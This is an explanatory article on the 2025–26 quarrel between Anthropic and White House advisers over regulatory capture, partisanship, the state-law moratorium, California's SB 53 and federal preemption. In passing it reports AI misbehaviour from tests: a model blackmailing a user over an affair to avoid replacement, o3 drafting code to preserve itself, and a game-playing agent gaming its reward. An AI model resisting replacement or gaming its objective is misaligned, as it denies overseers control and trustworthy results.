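# How Anthropic answered charges that AI safety is a partisan cause

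## The accusations of October 2025 and Jack Clark's replies

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence (AI) company that develops the Claude chatbot. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, founded it in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former employees of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Anthropic is known for emphasizing AI safety, meaning work and policy aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI, including misuse and loss of human control. It sells advanced AI and also campaigns for rules on it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic's claim to be more safety-conscious than its competitors rankled President Donald Trump's allies in the technology industry.

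In October 2025 the irritation became a public quarrel, at first between Jack Clark and David Sacks. Clark, a British former technology journalist, was a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. Sacks, a venture capitalist and podcast host, was the White House's "AI and crypto czar", the president's adviser on both subjects. He accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which is when a company or industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, for example with rules that small rivals cannot afford to meet. Within a week he had also accused it of partisanship, claiming that its safety policy served the Democratic Party or the political left.

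Evidence of regulatory capture often doesn't support a charge of partisanship, and vice versa, so a good reply to one accusation may not answer the other. A company could capture its regulators while donating only to Republicans, and a company full of committed Democrats could ask for rules that hurt its own profits.

### Clark's essay

Sacks was reacting to "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", a talk Clark had given at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley. Clark published it on 13 October in *Import AI 431*, an issue of his newsletter (Clark, 2025). The talk opens with a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. Clark said that in 2025 humanity is the child, but when the light goes on, the shapes are real creatures. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and complained that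 some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public otherwise.

Clark was frightened by AI behaviour that developers can neither fully explain nor predict. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before, showed more signs than earlier models of what researchers call situational awareness, sometimes acting as though it knew it was an AI tool. Clark did not mean that AI systems are conscious, and he wrote in a preamble that his feelings and policy ideas were the same whether or not a model has any inner life.

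Clark gave several reasons for his fear. Developers grow AI systems more than they design them, so each larger model has abilities that nobody planned. The systems also pursue goals that differ from what people want. His example was a game-playing program that he and Amodei had written about at OpenAI in December 2016. The program steered a boat in a race and earned points for hitting certain targets, so it kept circling the same targets, catching fire on each lap, and never finished. Clark saw no real difference between that boat and a language model trained to score well on a rough measure of helpfulness. His last reason was that AI had begun to write parts of the software used to build its successors. He conceded that no system yet improved itself without people, or wanted to, but he could not rule out that a later one would.

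Clark's policy request was rather mild. He wanted AI companies to spend less time persuading people of their own theories and more time listening, including to labour groups and religious leaders. He also said that people anxious about jobs should "force us to share economic data". People worried about mental health and child safety should force companies to monitor their platforms for harm and share the results, and people worried about misaligned systems should force them to publish what they know. Clark named no bill and did not propose licensing AI developers or limiting who may build AI.

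One passage does lend itself to a more hostile reading. Clark predicted that as the debate moved from experts to the general public, "far more drastic policy changes" would become possible, and that a crisis would give politicians "air cover for more ambitious things". Somebody who already distrusted Anthropic could read this as a plan to frighten people, wait for a disaster and then legislate. The context suggests otherwise, since Clark wanted a transparency regime in place before the crisis came. But a White House adviser hostile to new AI rules would probably be suspicious of a lobbyist who wrote this.

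### Two charges in one week

Sacks replied on X the next day, 14 October, that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg). He called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

The theory in those two sentences is that Anthropic scares the public, frightened state legislators pass laws, the cost of compliance falls hardest on young companies, and Anthropic, which can afford lawyers, is left with fewer competitors. The theory makes no reference to left or right.

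The dispute became political over the following days. On 15 October the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee argued in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025) that the company's principles had made it a target. Sacks denied it. "Nothing could be further from the truth," he wrote, pointing out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use, according to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. He blamed Anthropic for the conflict, and Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) quoted him as saying that the company's strategy was "to position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration".

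CNBC's *As Anthropic tries to keep pace with OpenAI* reported the examples Sacks gave in support of this. Amodei had supported Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, in the 2024 presidential election and had likened Trump to a "feudal warlord" during the campaign. Anthropic had published op-eds against parts of the administration's AI agenda, including the proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, and had hired officials from the Biden administration. Sacks said that after doing all this, the company should not complain to journalists about being singled out when the White House had only voiced a disagreement about policy.

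The items on the list are not equally relevant. The Harris endorsement and the warlord remark are good evidence about Amodei's politics in 2024, and they explain why the White House would not feel warmly towards him, but they are little evidence of whether Anthropic's proposals favour Democrats. The op-eds concern policy, but members of a president's own party also oppose some of his bills. The hires are the most relevant, because people who wrote the last administration's AI policy might well bring it with them, though that depends on who else the company employed.

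Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI and a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, extended the accusation from one company to a movement. According to Nolan, he argued that the AI safety lobby and effective altruism had long been allies of the left and were now angry at having lost influence. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. It has funded much AI safety work, and Anthropic's critics tie the company to it. Krishnan said an "AI safety industrial complex" was trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. Unlike Sacks's list, this charge includes an account of how a partisan movement could set national rules. California is a Democratic state and home to most of the industry, so a law passed there can bind companies everywhere without a vote in Congress.

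On 20 October Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a large donor to the Democratic Party, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". He also criticized unnamed laboratories whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist", apparently meaning Elon Musk's xAI. Hoffman is a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm that by his own account had invested in Anthropic. Sacks used the endorsement against the company, replying that "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump" had now vouched for it and that this was "all we needed to know". Musk added, "Indeed." Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator who wrote California's new AI transparency law, SB 53, also defended Anthropic, and Sacks treated his support as further proof that the company was promoting "the Left's vision" of AI regulation.

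This argument is weak. Hoffman had praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI in the same post, so if his approval makes a company an arm of the left, those three are too. His financial stake was a better reason to discount what he said. The inference is a little stronger for Wiener, since he and Anthropic had been on the same side of a bill.

Sacks made the partisan charge most plainly in the Hoffman exchange, writing that the real issue was Anthropic's agenda "to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* took this to refer to the company's opposition to the ban on state laws and its support for SB 53, which the outlet described as requiring large AI companies to make their safety protocols public. As described, that requirement has little to do with the political slant of a chatbot's answers. By this point Sacks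 had turned a dispute over who should regulate AI into a more inflammatory one over whether AI is left-wing.

### Clark's replies

Clark answered in two places, and in each he dealt with a different complaint.

Clark answered the charge of regulatory capture in a thread on X, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in full in *AI #138 Part 2*. Clark began with startups, which Anthropic was accused of harming. He wrote that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers and that thousands of new entrepreneurs were building companies on its coding models. Working with them, he said, had taught Anthropic that "simple regulations would benefit the entire ecosystem", especially if the rules exempted companies below a size threshold. Anthropic had already outlined such a threshold in its proposal for a transparency law.

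On state regulation, Clark wrote that transparency was "best handled federally" and that Anthropic had supported SB 53 because it was a light measure that would produce evidence for a later national rule. He compared disclosure to the labels on food, medicine and aircraft. He also argued that modest rules now would lower the risk of a restrictive overreaction later, as he believed had happened with nuclear power. He offered twice in the thread to work with Sacks.

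eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation* (2025) reported that Clark told Bloomberg he found the attack "perplexing" and that in "many areas we're extremely lined up with the admin". He said that where Anthropic had "a slightly different view", it gave that view in a "substantive, fact-forward way". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* added that Clark found it "very bizarre" that others were not doing the same. He said Anthropic would have preferred a national standard, but Washington had no record of moving quickly on large policy packages. He also asked whether Sacks, if he wanted federal regulation, had "published an approach for what federal regulation of AI could look like".

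That criticism was fair. Axios' *New AI battle* noted that both sides said they wanted some sort of federal policy. Until then, however, Sacks's guiding idea had been to unwind federal safety work and "let them cook". Nobody has drafted a national standard, so the proposal for one is a weak alternative to a state law.

The size threshold is the best part of Clark's answer on regulatory capture, because exempting small companies removes the most obvious way for regulation to crush them. His point about Anthropic's 300,000 customers is weaker, since a business can do well buying Anthropic's models in a market where nobody can afford to compete with it. Clark did not say whether startups that train their own models had asked for these rules, or what would happen to one that grew past the threshold. He also did not address the claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the wave of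 state bills, explaining only why it had backed one of them. Others disputed that claim. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* found "not much evidence" that the company had single-handedly caused the state laws, and Mowshowitz wrote that it had nothing to do with the origin of the bills. According to Mowshowitz, Sacks himself had praised SB 53 only a week earlier as a candidate for a national framework.

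Clark answered the charge of partisanship less fully, partly because he gave the Bloomberg interview before Sacks published his list and was responding to a vaguer suggestion of hostility to the White House. He said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in "many areas" but named none. His answer did not address the Harris endorsement, the warlord remark or the hires. Nor did it explain why, if the company was so closely aligned with the administration, its chief executive had been "noticeably absent from White House tech events", as Axios put it. Amodei addressed some of these points in a statement on 21 October.

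The two replies also fit together slightly awkwardly. Clark was "deeply afraid" and expected a crisis in the essay, but a few days later in the thread he was talking about product labels and customer numbers. Both can be true, and the essay did ask for a light disclosure rule, but someone who read the thread first would not guess how frightened he was.

### The dispute over sincerity

Fear-mongering normally means spreading fears one does not hold or exaggerating those one does, so much of the argument that week was about whether Clark believed what he had written.

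Most of those who spoke up thought Clark was sincere. Mowshowitz, a firm partisan of the safety side, collected several reactions. Roon, the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee with no commercial reason to do Anthropic a favour, wrote, "It's obvious they are sincere." The economist Samuel Hammond asked Sacks whether he had considered that Clark was simply being sincere. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, argued that nobody would publish something that sounds "as batshit to normies as this essay does" without believing it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, wrote from outside the field but with long experience of corporate spin. He judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and that the quarrel reflected a real philosophical divide about the technology. In his account, Sacks took AI's persistent mistakes on simple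 tasks as a sign of gradual progress in a healthy market, while Clark thought it too early to conclude that.

The strangeness of Clark's talk is limited evidence of his sincerity. He first gave it to a sympathetic audience at an AI conference, where it would not have sounded strange, and Axios suggested that Anthropic's regulatory efforts might help it recruit safety-minded researchers. The boat example seems better evidence. People do sometimes adopt a conviction because it is profitable, but Clark and Amodei were writing publicly about AI systems pursuing the wrong goal in 2016, more than four years before Anthropic existed and long before there was a market to protect.

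If Clark was sincere, the word "fear-mongering" is unfair to him. The charge of "regulatory capture" may still hold, because it depends on whom a rule benefits, whatever its supporters believe. 404 Media, which called the essay "self-serving sci-fi speculation", noted that many of the industry's harshest critics would agree with Sacks that talk of terrifyingly powerful AI makes the companies building it look more valuable, and that those companies can then use their importance to shape rules that suit incumbents. This could happen without anyone lying, but the charge holds only if the rules favour incumbents, which can only be checked by reading the laws Anthropic supported.

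Liron Shapira, a commentator who thinks AI development is extremely dangerous, accepted that Anthropic's employees were truly worried, but argued in a video debate with the YouTuber Rob Miles that this made the company hypocritical. Albergotti quoted him as saying that if Anthropic, with all its fears, goes on building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Axios raised a similar question about a company that professes "appropriate fear" while raising and spending billions to advance the technology. Unlike Sacks, who saw the fear as a sales tactic, Shapira thought it was justified and wanted Anthropic to act on it by stopping.

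Krishnan's version was subtler than Sacks's and deserves more attention than it got. In the long post that Mowshowitz quoted, he wrote that many safety researchers were his friends and did good technical work, and he accused them of lacking "epistemic humility on their biases" rather than of lying. He asked how many employees at these organisations put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 10 per cent, and why the same few donors, such as Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, funded most forecasts of AI progress. He also imagined someone in 1997 testing Google's search algorithm for biological weapons risk and declaring it a threat to mankind. On this view, Clark could be sincere and still be wrong, because people in a movement who all think alike can make the same mistake.

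Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded a fair amount of this. He wrote that parts of the safety community had relied too heavily on very short timelines and very high estimates of doom, and that forecasters had not always drawn on a wide enough range of expertise. He also granted that AI safety groups had lobbied, and had been influential "particularly on the previous administration". That is probably the strongest support anyone's admission gave to the partisan charge, and it came from an opponent of Sacks. But any lobby would be expected to have some influence on Democrats while they were in office, and that does not make its cause a Democratic one. Mowshowitz conceded less. He pointed out that hardly anyone had raised such alarms about search engines, while many people had worried about AI for decades. He added that Open Philanthropy had given $863,143 to Arvind Narayanan, one of the sceptics whom Krishnan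 accused the movement of ignoring.

The other common response was to turn the accusation back on the accusers. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that a "small handful" of associates of the investor Peter Thiel and executives from a16z and the data company Scale AI held every key AI post in the US government, "from which lofty position they tell us about regulatory capture". Gizmodo gave details about Sacks, who had co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. He and the firm said they had sold large parts of their AI and cryptocurrency holdings, but in July 2025 Craft led a $22 million investment in Vultron, a startup making AI tools for federal contractors. The announcement advertised that a White House AI adviser had co-founded Craft. In September Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, had written to ask whether Sacks had exceeded the 130 days a year that his part-time government status allowed.

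Anthropic also had interests at stake. It spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times the previous quarter's total, though technology firms had by then put more than $100 million into new political committees to promote AI in the 2026 elections.

The counter-charge does not clear Anthropic, which might still stand to gain from a regulated industry even if Sacks stood to gain from an unregulated one. But it removes any reason to accept the accusation on Sacks's word, as people might have done with a neutral official. The White House was arguing for the position that suited the investors who staffed it, and Anthropic for the position that suited its reputation, so motive alone could not settle the matter for either side. Sacks continued to argue from motive. In September 2026, after he had left the czar's post, the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic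 prompted new calls for AI regulation. Sacks suggested that the resignation had been "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

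## State AI laws: the federal moratorium and California's SB 53

Sacks based his complaint about state regulation on two things Anthropic did in 2025. It opposed a federal ban on state AI laws in June and endorsed a new California law in September.

### The moratorium

The House of Representatives passed the ten-year moratorium in May 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, the tax and spending package that carried much of Trump's domestic agenda. The law firm Goodwin (2025) estimated that the moratorium would have stopped more than 1,000 AI bills then moving through state legislatures. Nearly 100 state AI laws were already in force, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

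According to Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*, under the Senate's version a state that took money from a $500 million broadband programme could not pass AI laws. Republicans were using a budget process that did not require Democratic votes, and Quartz noted that the Senate might throw out a provision unrelated to federal spending.

Supporters wanted to avoid a patchwork of state laws, under which a company offering one model nationwide could face fifty sets of rules and would in practice have to build for the strictest. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) summarized their worry that a tangle of state rules would hurt innovation, and many supporters added that the burden would help China catch up. Sacks backed the measure, as did Michael Kratsios, another White House technology adviser. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax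 Bill* (2025) called it the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta.

That list of supporters is some evidence against the theory that state laws protect incumbents. If compliance costs keep small rivals out, the biggest companies should have welcomed state laws, but they wanted Congress to stop them. This evidence is not conclusive, because the thousand bills covered deepfakes, robocalls and much else, and a company can dislike most of them while gaining from one.

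### Amodei's essay

Amodei explained his objection to the moratorium in a New York Times guest essay on 5 June 2025. According to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, he called the motives behind it "understandable", since inconsistent state laws could be burdensome and weaken the country against China. But he thought ten years was too long when AI was moving so fast. He wrote that AI might change the world fundamentally within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off".

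He then described an experiment in which Anthropic gave its newest model access to a user's emails, which revealed an affair. The user told the model that a newer one would soon replace it, and the model threatened to expose the affair unless the user dropped the plan. bitxnewss' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* (2025), a copy of a CryptoSlate report, gives two more examples from the essay: OpenAI's o3 model had drafted code to preserve itself, and Google's Gemini was close to being able to help with cyberattacks. Amodei compared these tests to wind tunnel tests for aircraft.

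He argued that a moratorium without a plan for federal action would produce "the worst of both worlds", because states could not act and there would be no national policy as a backstop. He instead proposed a federal transparency standard. It would require developers of the most powerful models to adopt and publish testing policies, and to disclose what they had done in response to the results to make sure their models were safe. Meanwhile, states could pass narrow transparency laws, which the national standard could later replace.

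Amodei accepted preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter, as long as Congress replaced the state laws it removed. That is hard to describe as a left-wing position. The test results support his argument less than he seemed to think. They came from contrived situations, and while they give companies a reason to disclose their findings, as Anthropic had done here without any state requiring it, they do not show that states should be the ones to require disclosure.

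Amodei's critics mostly objected to what he said about states. Reason quoted Mittelsteadt, who thought national transparency regulation "absolutely the way to go" but expected fifty state transparency laws to be burdensome and perhaps to make models harder to understand. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said Amodei had misdescribed the choice, since the leading state proposals included audits, algorithmic assessments and in some cases criminal penalties, and blocking them would block much more than transparency. This was a reasonable point about the thousand bills, though SB 53 ended up containing none of those three measures.

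### The 99–1 vote

On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to take the moratorium out of the bill. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, cited that vote in October as proof that both parties had rejected the idea. (He also called the moratorium "a single proposed amendment". It was in the bill the House had passed, and the amendment was the one that removed it.)

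Senators were more divided than the vote count suggests. Days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had struck a deal with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who championed the moratorium. Inside Privacy reported that the deal would have cut the ban to five years and exempted certain state laws. Cruz said Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". Blackburn backed out less than 24 hours later, according to IAPP, and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in sponsoring an amendment to remove the ban.

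Cruz then voted to strip his own measure. He acknowledged that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, aggregoctt's copy of an Ars Technica report. Once he had given up, senators who liked the moratorium gained nothing by voting for it. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the larger bill, voted to keep it. Nobody knows how a vote on the five-year version would have gone, but it would surely have been closer.

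The better evidence of Republican opposition comes from before the vote, when 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium, along with 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states. Blackburn was worried about children's safety online and about Tennessee's Elvis Act, which bars people from using AI to mimic musicians' voices without consent. None of this depended on Anthropic's fears about powerful AI. But her argument resembled Amodei's: Congress had repeatedly failed to legislate on technology while states had passed laws, and it should not stop them until it had legislation of its own to offer.

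Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* listed those Cruz blamed for the defeat, including China, California's governor Gavin Newsom and left-wing groups that wanted "to use blue state regulations to mandate woke AI". He did not mention the Republican governors. When Sacks made the same argument about "Woke AI" and "Blue states" in October, it was at least three months old, and Cruz had used it to explain a defeat in which much of his own party took part. Opposing the moratorium is therefore almost no evidence that Anthropic serves the Democrats.

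### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 lends more support to the charge of partisanship. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows two sponsors, both Democrats, and a final state Senate vote of 29 to 8. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

SB 53 sorts companies by training compute and revenue (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer is a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

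The law deals with "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

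Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce these risks. They must review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They may not punish or silence safety staff who report serious dangers or breaches of the law. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

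SB 53 does not require companies to get the state's permission to train or release a model, or to pass a government test. Each large developer writes its own framework, so a company that makes vague commitments can easily keep them.

### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws, but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". It liked the bill's reliance on disclosure. It said SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the year before, had suffered from prescriptive technical mandates. It also argued that competition could tempt laboratories to cut back their safety programmes, and that a legal duty binding all of them would remove that temptation.

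Anthropic named three weaknesses in SB 53, and fixing each would require more regulation. It said the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, developers should have to give more detail about their tests, and regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changes.

Anthropic's endorsement gives critics some support, because it said the requirements "would formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed. A well-known way to gain from regulation is to back a rule that costs your own company almost nothing but costs less careful competitors something. But the expensive duties apply only to large developers, so the competitors affected would not be the startups that Sacks had accused Anthropic of damaging.

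### Who bears the burden

SB 53's requirements differ for a startup with $20 million in revenue that builds on another company's model, a developer with $100 million in revenue that trains its own frontier model, and Anthropic.

| Duty under SB 53 | Startup using another company's model | Smaller frontier developer | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | No | Yes |
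| Publish a transparency report | No | Basic facts | Basic facts and risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | No | Yes, normally every three months |
| Protect whistleblowers | No | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous channel |
| Civil penalties | None | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The startup has no duties. Fine-tuning the model it rents does not make it a frontier developer unless it uses more than 10^26 operations of its own, which it could hardly do by accident. An Nvidia H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a run of that size takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs roughly $140 million, which is seven times the startup's revenue.

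Smaller frontier developers have some light duties. Their transparency reports must give a website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. A company would publish most of this anyway. Smaller developers must also report incidents, tell safety staff about their rights and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state cannot fine them under the new chapter, but a safety employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees.

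Amodei therefore described the law incorrectly in October, in a statement he wrote to correct other people's inaccuracies. He wrote that SB 53 "is written to exempt any company with an annual gross revenue below $500M" and so applied only to the very largest AI companies. The law exempts companies below that threshold from the costly duties and the penalties, but those that train frontier models still have obligations. The mistake matters little in practice, since few companies with revenue under $500 million can spend $140 million on a training run, but it makes the law sound slightly more lenient than it is.

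A developer that exceeds the $500 million threshold takes on the full duties the following year, when it can presumably afford them. The threshold could change, because California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the act's definitions. The legislature also wrote in the act that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need "additional legislation". Critics who fear that light rules are a first step toward stricter ones can cite that passage.

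### The argument about moats

Sacks made a better version of his case on the All-In podcast on 27 March 2026. By then he had left the czar's post and was co-chairing the president's council of science advisers. He said Anthropic wanted "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", according to MRC Free Speech America, a conservative site. He acknowledged that the company's reasons might be ideological, but said this was still a form of regulatory capture because it helped big companies and created "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome".

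This version of the charge does not depend on whether Clark was sincere. Reason (2025) had similarly argued in November that regulation would benefit only Anthropic and other well-funded incumbents, which can afford to comply.

That description doesn't fit SB 53, which requires nobody's permission. It fit Anthropic's wishes better three months later, in June 2026, when Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough and that AI needed something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would test every model above a computing threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed.

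Tests of that kind have a fixed cost, which is a heavier burden for small companies. If an evaluation cost $5 million (an invented figure), it would take 5 per cent of the smaller developer's revenue and less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the $7 billion annual rate that Anthropic reported in October 2025. Amodei's outline used computing power to decide when the tests would apply and did not mention an exemption based on revenue. But $5 million is under 4 per cent of the cost of a $140 million training run, and the price of computing power keeps out far more entrants than the evaluation would. Sacks's argument depends on compliance being expensive compared with training, or on approvals being slow or political, and the last of these seems the most serious worry.

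Anthropic's answers address only part of this criticism. In October 2025 Amodei, like Clark, pointed to Anthropic's startup customers and to the size threshold it had proposed. The threshold is a good answer for SB 53, but the customers are not the new entrants Sacks had in mind. Amodei gave a better reply in the June essay, where he granted that regulators often lack the information to regulate well. He said this was why Anthropic had asked for disclosure first, so that later rules could target observed risks. He also wanted safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". This explains why Anthropic asked for disclosure before binding tests, but it does not reduce what those tests would cost a newcomer.

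### Preemption after October 2025

The moratorium's supporters tried again within weeks of the quarrel. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) describes a last-minute Republican attempt on 20 November to add preemption to the annual defence bill. It failed, and in December Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold broadband funds from some states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

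Other states followed California. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a $500 million revenue threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report critical incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic supported both, so it helped make Chilson's prediction that states would go beyond transparency partly true.

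In Congress, preemption was now paired with federal rules. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a House draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading laboratories twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Days later Anthropic announced its own legislative framework in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The company said Congress should preempt state law only if it passed a federal law at least as strong as the framework, and that preemption should be "surgical", leaving states free to regulate matters such as child safety.

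Politico then published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarized its terms. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and no other agency could suspend one. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, subjects that make up much of SB 53.

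This time the complaints came from the safety side. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July, and thought the company's business interests had prevailed over safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported Hashim's objection that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned, in the same article, that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

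Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft represented the June framework. The draft looks weaker than Amodei's June essay, in which the government would authorize and inspect private evaluators and could also block a model over automated AI research. Hashim, like Sacks, is in effect accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture, but Sacks thought the company gained from strong rules rather than weak ones. Anthropic also had a new reason to want limits on the government's power to block models, because export controls had shut down two of its own over the summer.

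Anthropic told lawmakers that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. In early December 2026, Amodei went further in a post on X. According to a translation in 凤凰网科技's Chinese report *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026), he admitted that the preemption clause had been too broad and that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a finished bill. He wrote that federal rules should serve mainly as a floor and that states should be free to set stricter ones.

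This is a change from June 2025, when he expected a national standard to replace state laws, because a federal floor would leave differing state laws in place. It also brings Anthropic closer to what Sacks had accused it of wanting. But by then some Republicans also backed the power to block dangerous models. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act included it, as did a Senate draft that *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described in September. Ted Cruz was one of the senators negotiating the Senate's bill.

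## Amodei's statement: government work, advisers from both parties and model bias

Amodei published his statement on 21 October 2025, a week after Sacks's first post. He wrote that managing AI's effects on society "should be a matter of policy over politics". He said that Anthropic, the administration and leaders of both parties wanted AI to benefit Americans and wanted the country to keep its lead.

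Amodei did not name Sacks. He wrote of "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims" and introduced the charges with phrases such as "some have suggested". He named Vice President JD Vance, who had said that AI would probably both help and hurt people and that "we" should maximize the good and minimize the bad. Amodei wrote that this "perfectly captures our view". Nolan took him to be using Vance's words against Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, but Vance's remark is so general that Sacks could have endorsed it too.

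Amodei answered complaints that Anthropic opposed the president's AI policy, hired Democrats, harmed startups and built biased models. He did not mention his support for Kamala Harris or his "feudal warlord" remark, which would have been awkward in a statement about his good relations with the administration.

### The evidence of agreement

Amodei began with government work. In July the Defense Department had awarded Anthropic a two-year, $200 million agreement to develop prototypes for national security. The General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, was offering them Claude for $1. Claude also ran on classified networks through the data company Palantir and was used at Lawrence Livermore, a national laboratory that designs nuclear weapons.

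Seeking this work counts against Sacks's charge that Anthropic wanted to be "a foe of the Trump administration", but only weakly. Companies often sell to governments whose policies they oppose, and OpenAI, Google and xAI had received similar defence agreements that July. The $1 offer is weaker evidence still, because it was closer to a promotion than a sale.

Anthropic praised the AI Action Plan, the national strategy that the White House published in July 2025, on the day it came out. It welcomed faster permits for data centres and power supply, wider federal use of AI, and research into how models work and how to control them. It said many of the recommendations matched its own advice to the White House in March. The praise came three months before the quarrel with Sacks, so it was not an attempt to placate him.

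The plan also kept an office in the Commerce Department that tests advanced models for national security risks. The Biden administration had founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and Anthropic (2025) had asked the new administration in March to preserve it. Trump's officials renamed it and continued its work. So at least one policy that both Anthropic and the Biden administration supported became Trump's policy too.

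The list of events is less impressive. Amodei had attended an energy summit in Pennsylvania, where he and Trump "had a good conversation". For White House events, he cited colleagues' attendance. Anthropic's chief product officer had gone to one on healthcare, and its head of external affairs had gone to one on AI education. This somewhat supports Axios's observation that Amodei stayed away from White House technology events.

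### Chip exports and the "single proposed amendment"

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "respectfully disagreed with a single proposed amendment" in the One Big Beautiful Bill, the moratorium on state AI laws. This is a roughly fair description of Anthropic's quarrel with that bill, but it would be badly wrong as a count of the company's disagreements with the administration.

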